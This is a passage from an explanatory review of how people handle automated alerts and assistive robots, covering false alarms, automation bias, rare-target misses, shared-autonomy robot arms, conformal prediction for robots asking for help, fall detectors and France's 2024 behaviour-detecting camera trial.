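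The reliability measure itself is a bigger problem for cameras. It is the share of all situations that the aid handles correctly, including those where it correctly gives no alert. The shop detector with 8% precision is 99% reliable on this measure and would pass easily. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the aviation software. It passed their 65% mark if they gave it credit for every pair of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and failed if they gave it none.

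Precision was no better as a measure, since Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and how much it helped. In one study they included, only 23% of the aid's alerts were correct, yet students searched much better with it than without it. The students had no other task, so a wrong hint did little harm. A wrong alert is more disruptive for a shop assistant who has to leave the till to look at a clip. The 70% figure should not be used to decide whether a camera system is good enough for people in either situation.

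### Crying wolf

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore an alarm, or to answer it slowly, after too many false ones. The slow responses in Dixon and colleagues' experiment are an example. Air traffic control looks like an obvious place to find it at work. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US en-route centres were nuisances. (They based this partly on whether controllers responded, so some of the nuisances could have been real warnings that controllers ignored.)

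Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, used radar data to examine how controllers responded to about 495 conflict alerts. On average, 45% of the alerts were false, with a range from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they responded no more slowly, and there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reports that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often at centres with more false alerts. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

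This is good evidence, from professionals doing their real jobs, that false alarms don't always lead people to ignore alerts. It probably doesn't apply to most camera operators. A controller is already following the aircraft on radar when the alert arrives and can quickly tell whether it is false, but a shop assistant who receives a ten-second clip has usually not been watching that customer. Controllers relied more on the system when a conflict was hard to picture, although they also complied with it less.

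The number of alerts differs too. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms*, a 2024 study of West African upper airspace, counted 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, or about one a day. At that rate, someone has time to look into each alert. The study still warns of a cry-wolf effect, particularly where false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms.

### Accepting a wrong alert

Operators can also believe an alert they should have rejected. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of examining the evidence. It produces errors of commission, such as stopping a customer because the software flagged her, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a theft because the software gave no alert. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices,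 and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A related problem, complacency, appears when people have other tasks competing for their attention, as most shop staff do.

Operators may dismiss a real alert if most alerts are wrong, or stop checking alerts if most are right. The same person can make both mistakes. In a study by Dixon and colleagues, students were slow to believe correct alarms but still accepted about a third of the false ones.

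How well people catch false alarms also depends on the kind of mistake. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), the false alarms were objects such as safety vests and posters of people, highlighted in images of railway tracks. Most people could reject a poster at a glance. Face recognition mistakes are much harder to spot because the software confuses people who look alike.

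Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well 801 untrained volunteers could spot false matches made by face-recognition algorithms. They took four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and, for each one, found pairs of different people that it would wrongly match. The pairs came from three bands of matching strictness. In the loosest, an algorithm wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, and in the strictest, between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Each volunteer saw nine false matches and three true ones, all from one algorithm, and rated on a seven-point scale how sure they were that the two photographs in each pair showed the same person.

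The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but they did worse on those from the stricter bands, and their success varied between algorithms. A stricter threshold removes the easy mistakes and leaves the ones that also fool people, so a buyer can't multiply the error rates of the software and the reviewer as if they were independent. If software wrongly flags 1% of honest customers and guards wrongly accept 10% of false alarms on average, a stricter setting that cuts the software's rate to 0.1% may push the guards' rate well above 10%.

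Edakoth and colleagues chose the hardest pairs within each band and used only 39 different pairs, so their results are closer to a worst case than to an average. But the test was easy in that the volunteers had no time limit and didn't know the algorithm's result, so automation bias couldn't affect them. An operator who opens a clip labelled "suspected theft" already knows the software's result.

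### When real events are rare

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made this prevalence effect widely known in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. Reducing the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

An operator who reviews alerts sees only what the detector flags, so the prevalence of real incidents they face is the detector's precision, the share of alerts that are correct. In the shop example, thefts make up 0.1% of visits but 8% of alerts, which is still low enough for the effect to appear in experiments. Each additional false alarm takes up the operator's time and makes the next real theft a little easier to miss.

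Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Sensitivity hardly did. What changed was the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they report a target:

$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

Suppose an operator normally catches 90% of thefts and accepts 10% of false alarms, which gives a criterion of 0. If thefts become rare and the criterion rises to 0.76, the same operator, with no loss of skill, will catch 70% of thefts and accept about 2% of false alarms.

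This shift is partly reasonable, because the expected-cost rule also requires stronger evidence when an event is less likely. The shift becomes dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as when screening bags for guns, and the operator still comes to require stronger evidence before responding.

The effect may be strongest for the rarest events. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches from an airport-security game. Players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

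Not every experiment finds such a large effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that many misses are hasty key presses, which people readily correct if the experiment lets them. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no prevalence effect even in novices, perhaps because the task was easy. Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. People who are repeatedly told that nothing was there come to expect nothing. Many operators get no such feedback, so the effect may be smaller on the job than in the laboratory.

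### Remedies

An alarm that is only on or off does not show how likely it is to be right. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms, which have several levels, such as "possible" and "likely". In their experiment, these alarms could help people divide their attention between two tasks.

Suppose the shop's 109 alerts split into 9 marked "likely", of which 5 are real, and 100 marked "possible", of which 4 are real. A busy guard who opens only the first group finds 5 of the 9 detected thefts by watching 9 clips instead of 109. The other 4 thefts are now in a group where only 4% of alerts are real, so the guard is more likely to overlook them. The grades are also only as reliable as the scores they are based on, and the video models tested earlier were often badly calibrated.

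People make poor use of confidence figures shown with alerts. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had help from an accurate aid (with a d′ of 3) that estimated its certainty in each judgement. They gave its advice far too little weight, and their results were close to those of the least efficient strategy the researchers had modelled for combining the aid's judgements with their own. Pairs of people worked together much more efficiently. Similarly, even the groups of students with the best cues in Wiczorek and colleagues' study would have done better by following the cues blindly.

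A human check may not always help. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks. The meta-analysis compared accuracy, but there are other reasons to put a person in charge. A guard can ask the customer a question and can be held responsible for what happens next.

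Explanations have mixed results too. Moghaddam and Alipour report that explanations raise people's acceptance of AI advice more than they improve joint performance, and reduce over-reliance only if they make the advice easy to check. A sentence such as "the customer concealed an item" gives a guard nothing to check. A more useful explanation would include a marked frame showing the item in the customer's hand just before it disappears, and the next minute of footage, in which she may take it out again. The experiments Moghaddam and Alipour review also link overconfident wording from language models to excessive reliance and more errors.

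Most attempts to remove the prevalence effect have failed. Forcing people to wait before they answered didn't eliminate it, and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at made no difference. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success by adding targets. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. The researchers then mixed in another 50 displays with known targets, which raised the apparent prevalence from 10% to 25%. With these additions, students found more of the real targets, with few false alarms.

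Airports already do something like this by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. But in Becker and colleagues' later experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the test targets resembled the real ones. Staged clips of people pocketing lipsticks might not help a guard notice goods hidden under a pushchair. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms.

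A second checker should help if the two people's mistakes are independent. If each misses 30% of thefts and either can raise the alarm, together they miss 9%, but they also raise more false alarms, since either one's mistake is enough. If both have to agree before anyone approaches a customer, false accusations fall, but the pair catches only 49% of thefts. In practice, mistakes are seldom independent, because both people see the same blurred clip and may assume that the other is being careful. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on second searchers inconclusive, with one study finding that they reduce the prevalence effect and another that they don't. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test images did no better than double screening.

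The result of a second check also has to reach whoever is acting on the first alert. At a Maryland school it didn't, because someone missed a message cancelling a false gun alert.

### How many alerts one person can judge

The simplest limit on false alarms is the guard's time. Suppose a guard can spare ten minutes an hour for clips and needs 30 seconds to watch each one and decide what to do. That allows 20 clips an hour. If 20 cameras each make a judgement every ten seconds, the system makes 7,200 judgements an hour, so its false-alarm rate has to stay below about 0.28%. At 1%, it would send 72 false alarms an hour, which would take 36 minutes to review.

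Even a guard with time to review every clip may miss thefts if few clips show one. If the cameras catch two thefts in a ten-hour day and the guard reviews 200 clips, only 1% of the clips show a theft, and people in experiments miss many targets that are about that rare. For one clip in ten to show a theft, the system could send only 20 clips a day, which requires a false-alarm rate of 0.025%, about a tenth of what the guard's time alone would allow. A retailer that can't get the rate that low could watch fewer places or look for fewer kinds of event, which would probably make better use of its guards than sending them everything.

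None of these experiments establishes a safe number of alerts per hour or a minimum precision. Five of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues analysed tested only students, and just one tested certified air traffic controllers. This may matter less than it seems, since Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the prevalence effect between novices and professionals. But controllers in the field showed little of the cry-wolf effect that students showed in the laboratory, so results about trust in alarms may transfer less well to working professionals.

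The high base rates in these experiments are a more serious weakness. The gauge failed in half of Dixon and colleagues' trials, and the digit 3 appeared in half of Wiczorek and colleagues' grids. Even in research on rare targets, most experiments used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%. There is a similar gap in the evidence on computer-security teams, who also face many false alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of 119 records, concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than tests of them in real operations.

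The stakes are also artificial. Students in Wiczorek and colleagues' study lost ten points for a wrong answer and found out at once. A guard who wrongly dismisses an alert may never find out, while one who wrongly accepts it has to face the customer.

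## Trials of assistive devices that act on a guessed goal

Someone steering a robot arm, unlike a guard reviewing alerts, soon finds out if the system has guessed wrong. The watched person is also the user, who usually wants help and can often correct a mistake as it happens. The case for acting on an uncertain guess is therefore stronger with assistive devices than in a shop, and holding back does more harm. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) mention a disabled man with access to a robot arm that has no automatic features. He told them that steering it to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes. Trials with their own robot, which did most of the moving itself, took a minute and a half on average.

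### How a device guesses the goal

Much of the difficulty of using a robot arm comes from its controls. Placing and turning the robot's hand takes six numbers, but a joystick supplies two or three at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes. In shared autonomy, the device estimates which object the user is reaching for and adds its own movements to the user's.

It starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each, then updates the probabilities with every movement of the joystick. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, use Bayes' rule:

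$$p(g\mid \xi)=\frac{p(\xi\mid g)\,p(g)}{\sum_{g'}p(\xi\mid g')\,p(g')}$$

Here g is a goal and ξ is the user's joystick input so far. The term p(ξ | g) comes from a model of a user who moves toward g fairly efficiently, so it is low when the movements are a wasteful way to reach g.

Suppose the user is equally likely at first to want a canteen, a block or a cup. The user then pushes left. In this invented example, 60% of people who want the canteen would push left at this point, as would 30% of those who want the block and 10% of those who want the cup. The probabilities become 60%, 30% and 10%. If the same percentages apply to a second push to the left, the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%.

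Javdani and colleagues infer the user's goal only from the user's inputs, not from the movements the robot adds. Otherwise, a robot that had drifted towards the canteen would count its own drift as evidence that the user wanted the canteen, which could make it move further towards the canteen and become even more confident.

The formula assumes that the user wants the same thing throughout, so if they change their mind, the new evidence has to outweigh all the earlier evidence. It also assumes that the right goal is on the list. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so if the user wants a spoon that isn't listed, the system can become confident that they want the cup beside it. The system in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) needs no list in advance because it finds objects with a camera on the arm, but the camera can also miss the spoon.

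### Waiting until one goal is likely

Policy blending is the simplest way to use the estimate. The device picks the most likely goal, works out how it would move there by itself, and mixes that movement with the user's:

$$\text{movement}=(1-\alpha)\,U+\alpha P$$

U is the user's command, P is the robot's, and α is the robot's share of control. When α is 0.25, a user command of 8 cm a second to the left and a robot command of 8 cm a second forward move the robot's hand left at 6 cm a second and forward at 2. The robot's share usually rises with its confidence in the guessed goal, so the device does little or nothing until one goal seems clearly more likely than the others.

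In a short 2012 paper, *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa tested how large the robot's share of control should be. Eight students used their own arm movements to steer a robot towards the farther of two objects. In the timid mode, the robot's share grew with its confidence but never reached full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over once its confidence passed a minimum. In half of the tasks, the researchers made the robot head for whichever object was nearer, which at first was the wrong one.

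Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. They took 30 seconds longer when the robot guessed the wrong object than when it guessed the right one. Overall, they took 19 seconds longer in the aggressive mode than in the timid one, but that difference depends on the researchers' choice to make the robot wrong in half the tasks. On hard tasks where the robot was right, every student was faster with aggressive help and preferred it. When the robot was wrong, students clearly preferred timid help. On easy tasks where the robot was right, they were split, and some accepted a slightly slower time to feel more in control.

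The robot's "confidence" in this experiment measured only how close the hand was to the object. A hand that passes a mug on its way to a box would make such a robot confident about the mug. Students also said that they stopped trusting the aggressive mode after seeing the robot go wrong, and that they couldn't tell from its movement whether it was right. A device can make this easier to tell by showing or announcing the object it has chosen, as the interfaces in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) do. In a longer paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

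### Taking steps that help with every likely goal

A device doesn't always need to know the goal to be useful. If the canteen, the block and the cup are all at the far side of the table, moving forward helps whichever one the user wants. Javdani and colleagues' method, hindsight optimisation, looks for such steps. For each possible movement a, it estimates the cost of finishing the task for every goal and weights those costs by the goals' probabilities:

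$$Q(a)=\sum_g p(g)\,Q_g(a)$$

The robot then makes the movement with the lowest expected cost. Suppose going forward saves 5 seconds whether the user wants the canteen or the cup, while turning left saves 7 seconds if they want the canteen and wastes 6 if they want the cup. Turning left is better only if 7p − 6(1 − p) > 5, where p is the probability that the user wants the canteen, so p must exceed about 85%. At 60%, the robot goes forward, while a blending system might still be waiting. If the hand is midway between two equally likely objects, no movement helps with both, and the robot leaves the movement to the user.

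The name comes from a shortcut in the calculation, which assumes that the true goal will become known right after the next step. The robot therefore never moves just to find out what the user wants, and never asks. Javdani and colleagues think this suits joystick control, since the user constantly supplies information and would probably find questions annoying. They also add a penalty for departing from the user's command.

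The researchers compared the method with blending in a trial with ten people, all experienced in robotics, who used both systems to grasp the three objects. With hindsight optimisation, people finished significantly faster, used the joysticks less and noticed that they were faster. But when they rated their preference from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), with 4 meaning no preference, the average was 2.9. With so few people, this was not statistically significant, but it does not support the researchers' prediction that people would prefer the faster system. One person said they had got quicker with hindsight optimisation but disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

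The split may come from how people worked with the robot. In the recordings, some people who liked the new method let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, even though at least one of them still finished faster with its help. A few thought they might come to like it with practice, so a one-session trial may understate how acceptable such help would become.

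Both groups' behaviour makes the estimate less reliable, because the model assumes that people steer as they would without help. Aronson and Short (2024) found that people deliberately change how they steer when a robot assists them. In one of their studies, members of the public picked up a cup even though the assistance was directing them to the wrong goals. A high success rate in a trial is therefore weak evidence that the device guessed correctly, since users may have worked around its errors.

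It also makes one popular way of adjusting help look risky. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes devices that take more control when the user seems to be struggling, for example by taking too long or giving erratic commands. Someone fighting a wrong guess would look much the same, so the device would take more control while heading for the wrong object, the combination that did worst in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment. Newer designs such as the one in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) adjust the robot's share of control gradually from the start of the task and respond when the user's intention changes, which should at least make a wrong guess easier to reverse.

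### Trials with disabled users

Students and roboticists can pick up the cup themselves, so their preference for control may not carry over to people who can't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a feeding robot with ten people with mobility impairments. In the fully automatic version, the robot made three decisions: how to spear a piece of fruit, when to offer it, and at what angle to offer the fork. It took an open mouth, detected by its camera, as a sign that the person was ready to eat. In the low-autonomy version, the user made these decisions and the robot carried them out. Three other versions automated one decision each, and the researchers staged errors in some of those trials.

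Participants agreed that the low-autonomy version took more effort than the fully automatic one, but they showed no clear preference for the versions that automated one decision, perhaps because automating a single decision hardly reduced the effort. Eight more people who watched videos of the robot showed no significant preference either. One participant disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command, though he also wanted to control the speed. Another was happy with automation but wanted the robot to ask him what to do when something went wrong.

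The six participants with the most severe limitations rated the robot higher than the other four did. This difference didn't depend significantly on how much the robot decided, so it is better evidence that the six valued the robot than that they wanted to hand over control.

On average, participants said they would tolerate errors in picking up food about 30% of the time and errors in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. These rates are averages over a meal, not limits on the chance of error in each action. A well-calibrated robot that acted whenever it was at least 70% confident would err less than 30% of the time, because it would often be more confident than that. The staged errors were also mild, because the robot always recovered on its next try. One was a five-second delay in approaching an open mouth, which no participant noticed.

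The way a robot asks also matters. People eating alone preferred to control the robot by voice, but they preferred a screen when eating with a caregiver. One participant said that the voice system interrupted and made conversation harder. The burden of a question therefore depends on whether someone else is at the table, although the expected-cost rule treats it as a single number.

Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let users decide how a robotic arm helped them. The arm used policy blending with three settings: the confidence at which the robot starts to help, the confidence at which its help stops growing, and the largest share of control it can take. Users could say "more" or "a little less" without having to understand the settings. An operator made the changes and let them try again until they were satisfied,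 which took about ten minutes.

Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, each did this for two tasks. In seven of the 34 rounds, the person chose settings that made them clearly slower than they had been with the maximum help, and in 14 rounds they chose settings that made them switch joystick modes more often. A designer who optimised for speed or effort would have overruled these choices. Between the first task and the second, the injured participants tended to ask for more help, while the uninjured ones asked for less, even though having less help slowed them down.

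Gopinath and colleagues also report that, with customised help, the injured participants performed statistically as well as the others. This means only that the remaining difference in speed was not significant, and a study with four injured people could easily have missed a sizeable difference. The finding that the two groups adjusted the help in opposite directions is more useful to a designer, because a default tuned on healthy volunteers would probably give injured users too little help.

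These trials support letting the user set the threshold for help. Both kinds of error mostly harm the user, preferences differ, and the right setting may change as a disease progresses or rehabilitation works. Such a setting is easier to offer if the software that estimates the goal is separate from the software that decides how to act on it, as in *GUIDER* (2026). But nobody can learn from ten minutes of practice how often a rare, dangerous error will occur. The feeding robot had limits that did not depend on anyone's preferences, including a protected zone around the face and a rule that the arm stops if it touches something on the way to the face. The manufacturer should keep control of limits like these.

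### Robots that ask for help

A robot that asks for help when it is unsure needs a threshold for when to ask. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting that threshold from examples. It turns a model's confidence scores, which may be badly calibrated, into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Its example is the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

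A language model first writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score. To decide which options to take seriously, the researchers collect N practice situations where they know the right answer, and calculate how far the model's confidence in that answer fell short of 100%:

$$\kappa_i = 1-\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

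Each shortfall is 1 − f̂(x)_y, where x is the situation, y is the right answer and f̂ is the model's confidence. The method sorts the N shortfalls from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as q̂, where ε is the accepted failure rate. In a new situation, the set contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂.

With 400 practice situations and an accepted failure rate of 15%, q̂ is the 341st smallest shortfall. If q̂ is 0.8, the set includes every option with a confidence of at least 20%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, the set includes both, and the robot asks which one the person means. With 85% and 10%, the set includes only the plastic bowl, and the robot goes ahead.

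The guarantee is that the right answer will be in the set at least 85% of the time, and it holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor. A worse model simply produces larger sets and more questions. In a kitchen experiment, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with the language model PaLM 2. When the researchers substituted GPT-3.5 in a test without the physical robot, it met the same target but needed help in 86%. (Strictly, the simple version of the guarantee averages over possible sets of practice situations. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cutoff so that it would hold for 99% of such sets.)

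Tasks with several steps need an extra precaution because an early choice affects what the robot faces later. Ren and colleagues therefore scored each practice sequence by its least confident correct step. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target of completing 75% of the tasks. It completed 74%, against 38% for a robot that never asked for help, but it needed help at least once in 92% of the trials. Because the person was simulated, the trials couldn't show whether people would mind these requests. At least one user of the feeding robot disliked being consulted at every step.

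The guarantee fails if new situations differ from the practice ones, such as when the robot has moved to another kitchen. It also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes every relevant object, and that the robot can carry out what it chooses. In the kitchen experiment, 87% of the plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average across instructions. If one instruction in ten is hazardous, a robot could include the right answer for 90% of ordinary instructions and only 40% of hazardous ones and still reach 85% overall. It may also be much less reliable when it acts without asking. In the kitchen, the robot acted without asking in about 33% of cases, and about 13% of all plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans were among the cases where it didn't ask, it was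 wrong in nearly 40% of those cases. Anyone using this method should therefore measure the error rate separately for actions the robot takes without asking.

*Conformalized Teleoperation* (2024) extends conformal prediction to robots that translate a user's inputs into more complicated movements. Brom's tests showed, however, that thresholds with a statistical margin can still miss their target on new items. Ren and colleagues' method also treats all wrong plans as equally bad, unlike Derner's cost table. Rahimi and colleagues' IntentVLM also lists candidate goals before choosing, but it always picks the highest-scoring one and never asks for clarification.

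### Staged falls and real falls

A fall detector has a much simpler task than a kitchen robot, but developers have often tested it on unrepresentative falls. Real falls are so rare that recording 100 of them would take about 100,000 days of wear, according to *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012). Most developers had therefore asked healthy volunteers to fall onto mats. Bagalà and colleagues ran 13 published algorithms on 29 real falls, nearly all by patients with a rare disease that resembles Parkinson's. On average, the algorithms detected 57% of these falls.

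| Detector | Staged falls detected | Real falls detected | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight algorithms by Kangas and colleagues | 76% to 97% | under 55% | fewer than 9 |
| Best compromise, by Bourke and colleagues | 100% | 83% | about 5 |
| Machine-learning detector (2017) | – | 80% (8 of 10) | 1 to 4 |

Volunteers know they are about to fall, and they land on something soft. The patients often hit a wall or a bed on the way down, or ended up on their knees and never lay flat. Many algorithms required a hard impact followed by a lying posture, so they missed these falls. Adding conditions, such as a minimum speed, made an algorithm more likely to miss a fall because every condition had to be met. When Bagalà and colleagues set two very simple algorithms to catch every fall in the collection, the algorithms raised between 22 and 85 false alarms a day.

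The detector in the last row comes from *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*. Its developers trained it on staged falls too, but they designed those to copy the most common ways older people fall, which may be part of the reason it did fairly well. It was tested on only ten real falls, however, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, reviewed 22 evaluations and confirmed that systems developed on simulated falls generally do poorly on real ones. Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, had better data and could both train and test their detectors on real falls, using 143 of them. In public trials in France, cameras had trouble with falls as well.

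Five false alarms a day add up to about 1,800 a year, so for a wearer who falls once a year, only about one alarm in 1,800 would be real. Bagalà and colleagues write that frequent false alarms are the main reason monitoring services reject these detectors. A detector this inaccurate can't reasonably call an ambulance by itself, so it needs some way of checking with the wearer.

### Calling for help unless the wearer cancels

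An older alarm, a pendant with a button, works only if the wearer presses it. Bagalà and colleagues cite evidence that some people can't press the button after a fall because they are injured or unconscious, and that others could press it but don't. If the wearer is lying still after a fall, the Apple Watch instead calls for help when a 30-second countdown ends, unless the wearer cancels, so someone who is unconscious doesn't have to do anything.

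This works only if people who are fine nearly always cancel. Suppose a detected fall has a 1% chance of being an emergency, and 95% of people in an emergency stay silent. If only 2% of those who are fine also stay silent, silence raises the probability of an emergency to 32%. If 30% of them stay silent, perhaps because they are hard of hearing or have left the watch on a bedside table, the probability rises to only 3%. Under the earlier assumptions about falls, sending an ambulance is justified when the probability of an emergency is above about 9%, so silence justifies a call in the first case but not the second. A manufacturer can measure how often healthy wearers miss the prompt, and should test older wearers at home as well as its own staff. A sensor that confirms the watch is on someone's wrist would also make silence more informative.

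An answer can also mislead, because someone who has fallen might truthfully press "I'm OK" in the first half-minute, before finding out that they can't stand. According to research that Bagalà and colleagues cite, up to 47% of people who fall without injury can't get up without help, and half of older people who lie on the floor for a long time after a fall die within six months, even if the fall didn't injure them. A better prompt would ask whether the person can get up, or the watch could check again a few minutes later if they still haven't moved.

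The length of the countdown has to suit the person as well as the emergency. Thirty seconds is short compared with the hours that some people spend on the floor, but it may be too short for someone who controls a tablet by sipping and puffing through a tube, as some people in the feeding trial did. The problem is harder with a robot arm near someone's face. Two participants in that trial had little or no neck movement, so the robot had to place the food inside their mouths. They couldn't turn away from the fork, so a robot would have had no grounds to treat their stillness as agreement to the next bite.

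## What public trials of behaviour-detecting cameras found

A passenger in a railway station can't cancel a camera alert as a watch wearer can, and usually won't know about it, so only the operator can catch the software's mistakes. France tested such cameras around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. The fullest account is the official evaluation committee's report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025).

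The four participants were the Paris police, the Paris metro operator RATP, the national railway SNCF and the city of Cannes. Between April and December 2024 they used the software at about 30 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. Cannes used a product from the company Videtics, and the others used one from Wintics.

The committee had an independent chairman, and its members included parliamentarians, academics and a lawyer. But the four users also had seats on it, supplied the figures and decided how to count. The committee visited control rooms, but this was only a partial check.

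### What the law allowed

The law that authorised the trial, passed in May 2023, allowed the software to send alerts but not to act on them. The software could report only the eight listed events, such as an abandoned object or a person in a forbidden zone. Operators could use it only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The law banned facial recognition, all other biometric identification and any link to other personal data. An alert could not by itself justify a decision about a person or a prosecution. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for no more than a month. The public had to be told about each use, but nobody could opt out.

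The list of events also limited what an operator could do with a correct alert. For example, the software could look for an unattended bag but not for its owner. The interior ministry separately ruled out systems that keep learning from the footage they process.

One case from SNCF shows how the rule about decisions worked. The software flagged someone in a railway tunnel, an operator saw the offence on the live video, and a security team went there and issued a fine. The written record mentions the operator but not the software, on the grounds that a human made the finding. That is consistent with the law, but the person fined could not learn from the record that software had alerted the operator.

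France's national human rights commission had warned in June 2024 that automation bias might lead operators to follow the software's suggestions without checking them. Neither product marked the part of the image that had triggered an alert, so operators had to find the reason themselves, sometimes by looking through other cameras. SNCF preferred this because it wanted its staff to judge the image without being influenced, but RATP would have liked the marking. The experiments on explanations described earlier give some support to RATP's preference, since a marked image makes an alert easier to check.

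### Correct alerts that nobody needed

The Comité d'évaluation distinguishes two kinds of false alarm. A technical false alarm is a mistake by the software, such as reporting a puddle as a suitcase. An operational false alarm is a report that matches the settings but is of no use to the operator, such as an alert about a maintenance worker whose job is to be on the tracks.

The boundary depends on what the operator wants. Suppose the software reports a suitcase that has had nobody beside it for a minute, while its owner is standing just outside the picture. The suitcase isn't abandoned, but the software has worked as configured, and an operator may be glad of the chance to check. SNCF judged objects by what they could hide, so it counted a broom or a bucket as irrelevant and a closed bag or a gas cylinder as worth a look.

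In the users' statistics, operational false alarms mostly count as correct alerts. The table therefore gives the useful alerts separately.

| User and period | Event | Alerts | Correct | False | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| RATP, Olympics | Overcrowding | 346 | 305 | 41 | 1 |
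| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 102 | 168 | 21 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Four types together | 431 | 386 | 45 | 55 |
| Cannes, film festival | All types together | 37,194 | – | – | 0 |

The last column mixes several definitions. RATP's 14 useful alerts match the number its operators passed to the security control room. SNCF's 21 are objects it considered relevant. The Paris police counted a detection as useful if it led the command room to act, yet the committee credits the software with only one police intervention in the whole trial. The other actions must have fallen short of an intervention or dealt with things officers would have noticed anyway. The Cannes figure means that none of the 25,639 alarms officers processed required anyone to go and look, and officers never got to the other 11,555.

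The share of alerts that are useful is the precision (the share that are correct) multiplied by the share of correct alerts that are useful. For RATP's intrusion alerts, that is 79% times 0.9%, or about 0.7%. Software that made no technical mistakes would have raised the share only to 0.9%, because nearly all the correct alerts were about people who needed no response. For SNCF's abandoned-object alerts, the share is 38% times 21%, or about 8%, and software without technical mistakes would have raised it to 21%. Better recognition would therefore help a good deal with objects but hardly at all with intrusions, where the gains would have to come from the settings, such as excluding the hours when maintenance crews are at work.

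Of the 102 objects that SNCF counted as correctly detected, 81 were cleaning or maintenance equipment. Employees also appeared often in the intrusion alerts because they enter forbidden zones every day. RATP promised not to use the images to discipline staff.

RATP's figures offer some evidence that operators don't follow alerts blindly. Its staff worked in a separate room, checked each alert, and consulted in pairs if they were unsure. They forwarded 14 of the 2,085 alerts. The statistics don't show whether any of the 2,071 alerts they dismissed deserved a response.

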